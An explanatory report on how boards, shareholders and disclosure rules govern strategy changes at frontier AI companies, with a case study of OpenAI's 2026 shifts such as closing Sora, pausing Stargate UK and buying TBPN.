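# Board oversight and investor disclosure of rapid strategy changes at frontier AI companies

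## How power is divided inside a frontier AI company

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which took over his AI business xAI in February 2026. These companies change products, customers, spending plans and safety policies several times a year. Corporate governance, the rules about who in a company may decide, who supervises, and who can dismiss whom, determines whether anyone besides the chief executive has a say in those changes.

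Each American state has its own company law, and a company chooses which state to incorporate in. OpenAI and Anthropic chose Delaware, and most of the rules described here come from its statute and courts. In 2024, SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas, which Fortune (2026) describes as friendlier to corporations.

### The chain of authority

Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and supervises the chief executive. The chief executive and the other senior officers hire the staff and run the business. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives an introductory account of this structure, in which the board exercises its influence mainly by choosing the chief executive.

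Shareholders own the company but cannot give orders. The law textbook on Open Casebook explains that they have no right to manage the business from day to day, and that every state has some version of the Delaware rule that gives this job to the board. That rule, section 141(a) in Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, places the company's business under the management, or the direction, of the board. The word "direction" allows directors to leave most decisions to executives.

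Shareholders keep a few powers, including votes on directors, certain major transactions and proposals from other shareholders. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director at any time without giving a reason. However, the company's charter, its founding document filed with the state, can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Only that class can then remove those directors without giving a reason. Anthropic's trust chooses most of the company's board through such a class.

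Shareholders' votes also depend on how many shares they hold, and some companies issue shares that carry extra votes. Meta asked its shareholders to elect twelve directors in May 2026, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* (2026). Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg could decide the result alone. He holds more than 61% of the votes with about 14% of the economic interest, according to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

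A board acts as a group, so a single director cannot instruct the chief executive to do anything. Under the Delaware statute, a majority of directors must normally be present, and a majority of those present decides. The board can delegate much of its power to committees of its members. According to *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state government's website, a board's ordinary business includes setting and overseeing long-term plans and strategies, and hiring and firing executives. The board therefore has authority over a change of strategy even when an executive proposes it and carries it out.

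One person can hold several of a company's top posts. Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a listed company sends to shareholders before a vote. Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX, and Fortune describes company rules that, in effect, allow no one but Musk to remove him. At Alphabet, by contrast, John Hennessy chairs the board and Sundar Pichai is chief executive.

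A board's legal authority over the chief executive may also be weaker than it looks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls how OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving.

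### What directors owe the company

Directors manage other people's property, and the law holds them to two duties in return.

The duty of care concerns how directors reach a decision. They must inform themselves and read critically what management gives them, but they need to read only what bears on the decision. A Delaware court asks how long they had, what they reviewed and whether they took expert advice. *The Delaware Way* gives the threshold for fault as "gross negligence", a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A charter can also free directors from paying damages for breaching this duty, but not for breaching the duty of loyalty.

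The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders. They may not push through an unfair deal in which they have a stake, try unreasonably to keep their seats, or profit from confidential information. They also may not let the company break the law because it is profitable, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that the company has compliance policies and that senior managers follow them.

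The business judgment rule protects directors who have met both duties. Under this presumption, a court will not second-guess a decision that a board made carefully, in good faith and with most of its members free of conflicts of interest, even if the decision later proves foolish. For example, a court is unlikely to fault a board for approving a huge, risky contract for computing capacity if the board studied it properly first.

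Courts examine a board's decisions more closely when there are conflicts of interest, though less often than they used to. *The Delaware Way* describes the older rule, under which courts closely reviewed any major deal with a controlling shareholder. Delaware amended section 144 of its code in 2025. Under the current code, approval by either an informed committee of directors with no stake in the deal or a vote of shareholders with no stake in it shields most such deals from challenge. A deal that takes the company private needs both approvals.

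### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* defines a PBC as a for-profit company whose managers must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and one or more public benefits named in its charter. The benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

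PBC directors may treat the interests of employees, customers or the public as ends in themselves, while directors of an ordinary corporation may serve those interests only as a means of raising long-term value for shareholders. On 29 July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, dismissed a shareholder lawsuit over the rescue of MPower Financing, a PBC that had run short of cash. A committee of independent directors had hired advisers, looked for other offers and accepted a rescue from two existing lenders, whose stake could rise from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85% (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). Directors of an ordinary corporation would have had to seek the best price for shareholders once control was changing hands, but the court held that PBC directors have no such single-minded duty.

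The ground for dismissal shows how much discretion PBC directors have. Under the statute, directors fulfill their duty if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The shareholders in the MPower case conceded that the committee was independent and challenged only its search for better offers, not how it had weighed the public benefit. The ruling is therefore good authority that directors may put a mission ahead of the share price, but it offers little help to anyone hoping to make them do so.

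PBC directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the stated benefit. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over how the directors balance competing interests. In a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports an $852 billion valuation for OpenAI, which makes a 2% stake worth about $17 billion. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares would meet the $2 million threshold for a listed company.

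A PBC must also give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has served its public benefit. The statement must include the objectives and measurement standards the board chose, and an assessment of the results. The company does not have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

### How a nonprofit parent differs from a shareholder

A parent company controls another company, usually by owning most or all of its shares. Alphabet owns all of Google and takes all of its profits, so it has an investor's interest in Google. A nonprofit parent has no owners. Its directors must serve a charitable purpose, and state attorneys general can enforce that duty.

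OpenAI has a parent of this second kind. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the holdings in OpenAI Group PBC at the reorganisation of October 2025: 26% for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for employees and other investors. With ordinary votes, the Foundation would have been a large minority shareholder, slightly behind Microsoft. It controls the company through special rights to appoint every director and replace any of them at any time, whereas an investor who disagrees with the company's direction can sell the shares or vote against a director.

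The OpenAI Foundation's purpose also affects decisions at the for-profit company below it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general obtained terms under which the company's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" on questions of safety and security. The usual three-way balance of a PBC therefore doesn't apply to those questions. The Foundation still has a financial interest in the company, a 26% stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

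### What private and listed companies must publish

OpenAI is a private company as of December 2026, so its shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Private companies give investors the information their contracts require and choose what to release to the public. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, "They're not required to make very much public," when discussing how hard it is to judge whether such a company is well governed.

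A listed company publishes reports on a schedule through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share markets. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* is an annual report that describes its business, risks and properties. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) updates the accounts for one quarter. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) covers who the directors are, which of them are independent, which committees they sit on and how often they met. Other rules require faster notice of certain events.

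A private company that goes public discloses information in stages. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, which let the agency's staff review it before investors could read it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. The registration took effect 23 days later, on 18 November, when Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, an offering of about $81 billion. Trading was due to start the next day. The SEC does not judge whether the shares are a good investment or whether the governance is sound, and the cover of the S-1 carries a warning that no regulator has approved the securities. OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, and Dina reports that its finance chief told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner.

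A stock market listing gives the public more information but does not necessarily give new shareholders much power. Anthropic and SpaceX both count as "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules, a status for companies in which one person or group holds most of the vote. Controlled companies can claim exemptions from some governance requirements, and SpaceX said in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it intends to do so.

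### The main developers in December 2026

| Developer | Legal form | Listed or private | Who elects the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC with a nonprofit parent | Private | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | Listed on Nasdaq since November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; shareholders elect three, with 50.1% of that vote in the founders' hands |
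| Google DeepMind, within Alphabet | Part of an ordinary corporation | Alphabet is listed on Nasdaq | Alphabet's shareholders elect all its directors every year |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Listed on Nasdaq | Shareholders, with most votes in Zuckerberg's hands |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Texas corporation | Listed since mid-2026 | Holders of Class B shares elect a majority, and all shareholders elect the rest; Musk controls both votes |

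### The difference in pace

Alphabet's board met eight times in 2025, and its audit committee met thirteen times. A new risk and compliance committee, created in October, met once before the year ended. The executive committee, whose remit includes "certain high-level business and strategic matters", did not meet. Financial reporting is even slower. Meta (2026) published its January to March results on 29 April, so investors saw the financial effects of a decision made in the first week of January almost four months later.

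SpaceX's AI business shows how much can happen in that time. The company acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 and, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), planned to focus on data centres in orbit. By 20 May, fifteen weeks later, its public filing showed a contract to supply computing capacity to Anthropic, a direct rival of xAI, for $1.25 billion a month. At that rate the contract would bring in $15 billion a year, about four-fifths of the combined business's 2025 revenue.

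Delaware law lets boards act quickly. Directors can meet by telephone, or act without meeting if all of them consent in writing, as Alphabet's full board did once in 2025. But a quick vote is of little use if directors hear about a change after executives have signed the contracts, or have had no time to study it. Frontier AI companies can change direction within weeks, while their boards meet a few times a year and investors receive reports every quarter.

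## What counts as a change of strategy

A board that meets a few times a year cannot review every product decision, so its directors need a way to identify the important ones. "Change of strategy" has no fixed legal meaning. A workable definition is any decision that moves a large share of the company's cash, compute or staff, is hard to reverse, or contradicts what the company has told investors or the public. Compute is the computing capacity that a company buys, or rents under long contracts, to train and run its models.

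### The three tests

The share test is relative. A few hundred million dollars would be a huge outlay for most companies, but OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Compute can matter more than cash. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that all the frontier AI companies are short of processing power for both research and commercial work. A product that uses many chips therefore leaves fewer for other work.

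A board that learns of a decision late can correct more of it if the decision is easy to reverse. A company can restart a paused project within weeks if it still has the team and the chips, but it cannot easily recover a building site that a rival has taken or a research team that has left.

The contradiction test applies however much money is involved. Investors, customers and governments make plans based on a company's public statements, and a cheap reversal can disrupt those plans as much as an expensive one. The test does not cover instructions to staff, because the company did not issue them for outsiders to rely on.

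Product updates fall outside the definition, even when they resemble strategy changes, because they carry out a strategy the company already has. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, during an internal alarm about competition from Google. But *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told reporters the model had been in the works for months.

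A missed forecast is an outcome, not a decision. OpenAI reportedly missed its internal target of 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI is 'strongly positioned,' says Wedbush's Dan Ives*). Executives may change strategy in response, and the board should hear about both the miss and the change, but it can only approve or refuse the change. A corporate restructuring, such as OpenAI's in October 2025, changes who owns or controls a company but may not change its products or spending.

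Gradual drift from a founding purpose is the hardest change to catch, because each step may be too small to meet any of the tests. Kahn and colleagues write that OpenAI's mission has evolved under the growing pressure to build a sustainable business. There was no single date on which directors could have voted on that change. A board can notice drift only by periodically comparing the company with its stated purpose. A public benefit corporation can do this when it prepares the statement it must give its shareholders every two years.

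### OpenAI's changes of course, December 2025 to December 2026

Evans (2026) lists OpenAI's ventures from the previous year: two app platforms, a browser, a social video app, a partnership with the designer Jony Ive, medical research and advertising. Over the next twelve months, the company dropped, delayed or shrank several plans. The press reports on those decisions mention no board vote, review or briefing, but companies seldom publicise such things, so the directors may still have been involved.

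On 1 December 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Google had released a strong new model, Gemini 3 Pro, the month before. Altman delayed work on advertising, shopping agents and Pulse, a more personalised assistant, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025).

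Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI was counting on revenue from some of the delayed projects to break even by 2030. But the company planned to end the code red after eight weeks, and it had called shorter ones before, in response to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to Anthropic's Claude. The code red redirected staff temporarily and was easy to undo. OpenAI did later start selling advertising, and said in December 2026 that its advertising business was growing fast.

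**The turn to coding and business customers.** In mid-March 2026, Simo told a staff meeting, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." The remark leaked to the Wall Street Journal. According to Gizmodo, Simo asked staff to concentrate on productivity, particularly for businesses. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, benefited most. Heath (2026), who interviewed the Codex leadership that month, describes the tool as the centre of a major shift, with resources moving over from "side bets".

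*OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts*, a Financial Times article in the Irish Times, indicates the scale of OpenAI's change of strategy. In April, businesses supplied about 40% of the company's revenue, and it expected them to supply half by the end of the year. It also planned to nearly double its headcount, to 8,000. In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors that the business side had become bigger than the consumer side (Parekh, 2026, *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman*).

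This turn clearly passes the share test, but it may be fairly easy to reverse. An anonymous source who had worked on OpenAI's computing supply told the Financial Times that moving compute from consumer to business products is "trivial". The turn also has no clear starting date, since Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, had already said in December 2025, "I wake up every day and think about enterprise."

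On 24 March, OpenAI said it would close Sora, its video generator, six months after launching the Sora app. At the launch, it had suggested that the technology might be the "GPT-3.5 moment for video". Downloads surged at first but had fallen 45% by January. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced the closure in a four-sentence post shortly after the Wall Street Journal reported the plan.

Estimates of Sora's cost differ by a factor of fifteen. Kotaku reports that one anonymous source told the Journal Sora was losing about $1 million a day, while Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate of $15 million a day for generating users' videos. The lower figure comes to $365 million a year, less than 1% of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. The higher one comes to about $5.5 billion, or 12%, and only that would clearly pass the share test. Sora's closure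 counts as a strategy change in either case because it reversed a public commitment to a product and ended Disney's planned investment. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also cancelled training runs for new video models, which would slow a return to the market.

At the staff meeting that day, OpenAI also announced that Altman would give up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on raising capital and securing data centres, a change that drew less notice. Chief research officer Mark Chen took over safety and president Greg Brockman took over security, according to The Information, as cited by Axios.

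Two days later, OpenAI put a sexually explicit version of ChatGPT on hold indefinitely. Altman had announced it in October 2025, and the company had delayed it twice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that some employees doubted the product fitted the company's mission and that investors worried about the company's reputation. OpenAI had never released the product and could revive it after the research it says it wants to do. The decision counts as a strategy change only because it reversed a narrow public promise.

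In February, OpenAI decided to rent more servers from cloud providers instead of building its own data centres, according to *OpenAI puts Stargate UK data centre project on ice* (Chiou, 2026). In early March, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had dropped plans to enlarge their site in Abilene, Texas, after long talks about financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Oracle called the reports about Abilene false. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026), the dispute concerned 600 megawatts of extra capacity, and Oracle maintained that its wider 4.5-gigawatt agreement with OpenAI was on track.

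OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, then confirmed publicly that the company had considered the expansion and chosen other locations. Later that month Microsoft took over a neighboring project that OpenAI had declined (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*). OpenAI would therefore struggle to get that site back. But 600 megawatts is less than a tenth of the 8 gigawatts that OpenAI told investors in April it had secured, and building the same capacity elsewhere does not change the strategy.

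On 9 April, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, which it had announced the previous September, and blamed energy costs and regulation. The project was to start with 8,000 AI chips and perhaps grow to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). The project's value is unclear because the Financial Times article puts the data centre at $30 billion, while McMahon and Kleinman, in *OpenAI pauses UK data centre deal over energy costs and regulation*, give a similar figure, £31 billion, for a wider package of technology investment in Britain.

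The change in the total is far larger than the change at any one site, so a board that looked only at individual sites could miss it. In November 2025, Altman described commitments of about $1.4 trillion over roughly eight years. Futurism reports that OpenAI later told investors it was aiming to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the cut is smaller than they suggest, but it still passes both the share test and the contradiction test.

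Simo went on medical leave from OpenAI in early April. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reports that Brockman took over the product organisation and Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to special projects. Simo formally stepped down in July. In August, Lightcap announced his departure, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left after eight months. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that Brockman had called Dresser to tell her that her time at the company was ending.

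The departures and Simo's leave for health reasons changed who makes the strategy, though they were not strategy changes in themselves. Altman remained chief executive, but Parekh writes that by late August Brockman ran virtually the whole commercial operation.

On 3 December 2026, Brockman told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would be OpenAI's guiding measure, ahead of weekly users. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*, explains the phrase as the present value of future sales. At a discount rate *r*, revenue *R* expected in *t* years counts as *R*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. At an illustrative rate of 50% a year, $100 expected in six months counts as about $82, and $100 expected in two years as about $44. This measure favours projects that bring in revenue soon. Brockman also asked staff to plan around six months, because "two years is an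 eternity in AI".

If managers follow the memo, it will affect how they assign people and compute throughout the company, so it passes the share test. Brockman did set limits, saying that OpenAI will keep some long-term bets, such as AI drug development, and that staff should resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission". The memo is also relevant to the slower question of drift, because it ranks revenue first among business metrics.

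| Date | Decision | Sums or scale reported | Tests passed | Basis for the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | "Code red" | None; eight weeks | Share, temporarily | Anonymous sources; Simo later on record |
| Early March 2026 | No expansion at Abilene | 600 megawatts | Reversibility, for that site only | Anonymous sources; OpenAI confirmed the choice; Oracle disputed the reports |
| Mid-March 2026 | End to "side quests"; turn to coding and business | Business revenue to rise from about 40% to half of the total | Share | Leaked staff meeting; The Irish Times |
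| 24 March 2026 | Closure of Sora | $1 million or $15 million a day | Contradiction; share only on the higher estimate | OpenAI on record; the lower cost figure is from an anonymous source |
| 26 March 2026 | Adult chatbot on hold | None | Contradiction | OpenAI on record; objections reported by the Financial Times |
| 2 April 2026 | Purchase of TBPN, a talk show | "Low hundreds of millions of dollars" | None clearly | OpenAI on record; price from an anonymous source |
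| 9 April 2026 | Pause of Stargate UK | Up to 31,000 chips | Contradiction | OpenAI on record |
| By late April 2026 | Smaller spending plan for compute | Before: about $1.4 trillion over roughly eight years; after: about $600 billion by 2030 | Share and contradiction | Altman on record for the earlier figure; press reports of what OpenAI told investors for the later one |
| July and August 2026 | Departures of Simo, Dresser and Lightcap | None | None by themselves | Parekh; The Information |
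| 3 December 2026 | Revenue as the guiding measure | Annualised revenue of about $50 billion, nearly 20% below target | Share | Memo seen by Bloomberg |

The public usually learned of OpenAI's strategy changes from the press first. Journalists obtained the code red memo, the "side quests" remarks and Brockman's memo, and they reported the end of Sora and the pause in Britain before OpenAI confirmed them. The TBPN purchase was an exception, because OpenAI published Simo's message to staff the same day.

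### The TBPN purchase

TBPN is a three-hour talk show about the technology business that streams every weekday. OpenAI bought it about two weeks after Simo warned about side quests, and Simo announced the deal. OpenAI (2026) gave no price. One anonymous source put it in the low hundreds of millions, which is surprisingly high for a company that expected a little over $30 million in advertising revenue that year, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires tech industry podcast company TBPN* (2026).

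Even at $300 million, the purchase would use less than 1% of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. The company could also sell or close the show, though perhaps at a loss. The difficulty is the apparent contradiction. An OpenAI executive, whom the Financial Times did not name, replied that the show was not a side quest because it doesn't drain computing resources.

That reply addresses compute, OpenAI's scarcest resource, but not Simo's complaint about distraction. When OpenAI closed Sora, it said it wanted to focus its people as well as its compute on fewer things. The compute argument would also excuse almost any purchase outside AI.

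Simo gave a stronger justification in the announcement, arguing that OpenAI's mission gives it a responsibility to make room for "a real, constructive conversation" about AI, and that TBPN's team would help with communications and marketing while the show kept its editorial independence. If that is the purpose, the deal supports the existing business and adds no new product line. Critics accept that this is the purpose but object to it. In Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), the historian Margaret O'Mara said OpenAI is "trying to control the conversation within the industry."

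On balance, the purchase was not a change of strategy. Simo gave the instruction about side quests to staff, and outsiders learned of it only through a leak, so OpenAI broke no promise to investors. A director would still have had good reason to ask which projects the instruction covered, because a board can't easily hold executives to a policy if they can make unexplained exceptions to it within weeks.

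### Loss of direction or adaptation

Some observers see this record as evidence that OpenAI is losing direction. Jai Das, president of the investment firm Sapphire Ventures, which has no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, called OpenAI "the Netscape of AI", after the early internet company that Microsoft overtook. The best evidence for this view is that OpenAI kept changing what it considered its core business. In December 2025 that was ChatGPT, and Altman delayed work on AI agents to protect it. By April, people familiar with the strategy had told the Financial Times that Codex might eventually take priority over ChatGPT. In December 2026, Brockman gave less weight to the number of weekly users, the usual measure of ChatGPT's success.

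The other reading is that OpenAI was responding to a change in the market. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, driven by its coding tools, and it would have been strange for OpenAI to keep to a plan made before that. One major investor told the Financial Times that OpenAI had been making too many bets and was now concentrating on a few. Evans sees the abandoned projects as experiments in search of an advantage more durable than a model that rivals can match. On that view, closing the failures is part of the method, though Evans doubts that OpenAI has found its advantage yet. Parekh sees even the departures as "a deliberate re-planting of responsibilities".

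OpenAI's revenue is inconclusive, because growth can come from a price cut and a company can miss a target because it set the target too high. By late August, OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% since the start of the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, after it released a cheaper rival to Anthropic's best model. By the end of November the figure was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below target.

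How executives made each decision would be better evidence. A company that is adapting decides in advance what a project must achieve and stops it when it falls short. Sora partly fits this description because its users had fallen from about 1 million to under 500,000, but OpenAI has not said how many users would have been enough to keep it going. An adapting company's later decisions should also build on its earlier ones. From March to December 2026, most of the large changes favoured business customers and revenue, which looks like adaptation. The switch of priorities between December and March and the TBPN purchase fit that pattern less well.

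If OpenAI closed Sora as part of a change of strategy, the compute this freed should also have gone to coding and business products and stayed there. Records of how much compute each product received would show whether it did, and board papers would show whether directors compared the alternatives beforehand. As a private company, OpenAI does not have to publish either.

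## Which changes a board must approve

Delaware law did not require OpenAI's directors to vote on closing Sora or on turning towards business customers. Section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law puts the board in charge, but it does not list decisions that directors must make themselves or set an amount above which executives need permission. Most requirements for board approval come from a company's own rules and contracts.

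### What the statute reserves

Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum* lets a board give almost all of its power to a committee, which can have just one member. The committee may not change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or approve anything the statute requires shareholders to vote on, except the election and removal of directors. Within those limits, one director could lawfully approve a $100 billion contract. The charter can also give the board's powers to someone else.

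Only a few acts need both a board resolution and a shareholder vote. For a merger, Delaware Code's *§ 251. Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations* requires the directors of each company to approve the agreement and declare it advisable. Holders of a majority of each company's outstanding voting shares must then adopt it. This is harder to reach than a majority of votes cast, because not voting has the same effect as voting no. If a company has 1,000 voting shares and the holders of only 700 vote, the merger still needs 501 votes in favour.

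Dissolving the company requires the same two votes, as does selling all or substantially all of its assets under Delaware Code's *§ 271. Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure*. Amending the charter normally requires them too. However, directors may pledge all the company's assets as security for a loan without asking shareholders, unless the charter requires a vote. If the company fails to repay, the lender can take those assets without a shareholder vote.

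A company's choice of products, customers and suppliers is not on the list, however large the sums.

### What removes the business judgment rule's protection

The business judgment rule protects directors who vote for a risky plan, but a conflict of interest can remove that protection. If most of the directors have a personal interest in a deal, they must generally prove in court that it was entirely fair to the company, according to *The Delaware Way*. Directors also lose the protection if they act in bad faith or are grossly negligent. A board that approved a ten-year contract in an hour, without asking about its cancellation terms or seeing a demand forecast, would risk a finding of gross negligence.

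AI companies' suppliers are often also their investors, which can lead to conflicts of interest on the board. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the chipmaker NVIDIA, both of which also supply the company with compute. Those investments alone do not give OpenAI's directors a conflict, but a director who was also an officer of a supplier, or had a financial interest in it, could have one. Under section 144, a company can shield a deal involving such a director by disclosing the facts and getting approval from directors who have no stake in the deal. If most of the board has a stake, a committee of at least two directors without one must approve or recommend the deal.

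Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, and from experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. If a board approved a contract because of a finance chief's careful forecast, and customer demand then collapsed, the directors would probably not be liable. If directors never considered a matter, the rule has no decision to protect, and their separate duty of oversight applies instead.

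### How companies add reserved matters

A reserved matter is a decision that a charter, contract or board resolution keeps for the board, a class of shareholders or a named investor. The simplest kind is a spending limit. A board might let a department head commit the company to $5 million and the chief executive to $100 million, and decide on anything larger itself. These sums are illustrative, since companies rarely publish their limits. How spending is measured matters as much as the sum. A ten-year contract at $90 million a year is within a $100 million limit on annual payments, but its total value is nine times the limit if the limit applies to the whole contract.

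Committee charters, which set out each committee's job, can also reserve matters. A finance committee can block a large contract if its charter says it must "approve" such contracts, but if it may only "review" them, it has oversight without a binding vote.

Investors in private companies often negotiate vetoes as well, typically over new shares, large debts or a sale of the company. These vetoes protect the value of the investor's stake, so they protect a public mission poorly. An investor can also waive a veto in exchange for something else.

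The strength of a reserved matter depends on the document that contains it. If an executive breaks a spending limit, the board can discipline or dismiss the executive, but a supplier who reasonably believed the executive had authority can usually still enforce the contract. A clause in the charter is harder to evade. In *Stream v. SeeCubic*, the company's charter required a vote of the Class B shareholders for any disposal of substantially all its "assets or intellectual property". The insolvent company had agreed to transfer assets to its secured creditors without that vote. Delaware's Supreme Court enforced the clause, and the law firm Stradley Ronon explains that even a failing company needs its shareholders' approval for such a sale.

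Delaware later narrowed the effect of that ruling. For charter clauses that took effect in August 2023 or later, a shareholder veto over asset sales covers certain transfers to secured lenders only if the clause expressly mentions them. An investor who wants to be able to veto such a transfer of a company's chips or model weights therefore needs a clause that mentions these transfers.

### Five decisions at one company

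Suppose a private Delaware public benefit corporation limits its chief executive to commitments of up to $100 million, counted over the whole life of a contract. Its investors hold the usual vetoes.

| Decision | Who must approve by law | Who usually must approve under internal rules or contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a product | Nobody beyond the executives to whom the board has delegated the business | Nobody, unless a partner's contract gives it a say |
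| Buying a company for $200 million in cash | The board, or whoever holds its delegated authority; no vote of the buyer's shareholders | The board or a committee, because the price exceeds the limit |
| Signing a ten-year compute contract | The board, or whoever holds its delegated authority; no shareholder vote at any size | The board or a finance committee; lenders or investors if their agreements restrict long-term obligations |
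| Changing the public benefit named in the charter | The board and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares | Investors, or a body with special rights over the company's mission |
| Merging with a company of similar size | The boards and shareholders of both companies | Investors with a veto, and often lenders |

The closure would not need a shareholder vote, even if the product were the company's largest, because the statute covers only sales, leases and exchanges of assets.

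If the acquisition involves a merger, the target's directors and shareholders must approve it. The buyer's shareholders might not vote, because a company that survives a merger can skip its own shareholder vote if its charter and existing shares stay the same and it issues new common shares equal to no more than 20% of those outstanding. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so shares worth $200 million would be about 0.02% of the total.

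*The Delaware Way* notes that a charter typically permits any lawful business, so a research laboratory could become an advertising company without amending its charter. Shareholders get a vote only if the company changes its purpose by rewriting the public benefit named in its charter. At Anthropic, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so such an amendment could not pass a general vote without them.

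### The argument for leaving product strategy to executives

The usual case for keeping boards out of product decisions has four premises:

1. Product markets change within weeks, and rivals gain ground while a company waits for a board meeting.
2. Executives know more than directors about the technology, the customers and the competing uses of scarce chips.
3. People who judge a failed project afterwards tend to forget how reasonable it looked beforehand. Executives who expect such judgments will avoid risks worth taking.
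4. The board can correct a poor product decision later, by reversing it or by replacing the people who made it.

The conclusion is that directors should choose good executives, agree on aims with them and check the results.

Speed is a real concern, although directors can meet at short notice. The premise about expertise is also sound, but directors rely on the executives whose plans they are judging for information.

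*The Delaware Way* uses the point about hindsight to explain why courts should defer to boards, since rational shareholders would not want directors to fear punishment for risks taken in good faith. That supports judging failures leniently, but it doesn't justify skipping a board vote, because a board that votes before a project starts has no hindsight.

Whether a board must approve a change therefore depends mostly on whether it could correct a mistake later. For ordinary products, it usually can. OpenAI could end its code red after eight weeks, and it could bring back the adult chatbot it shelved. A board that insisted on approving such decisions would slow the company down and gain little.

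### Compute contracts can settle the strategy first

The argument for leaving decisions to executives applies poorly to a ten-year compute contract. The board has time to meet while the company is still negotiating. Executives know more about chips than most directors do, but nobody knows much about what demand for AI will be in 2036. Once the company signs, it still owes the payments if a new chief executive takes over.

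Anthropic has a contract of this length with Amazon. InterCapital lists it at more than $100 billion over ten years from 2026, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Spread evenly, that is more than $10 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion.

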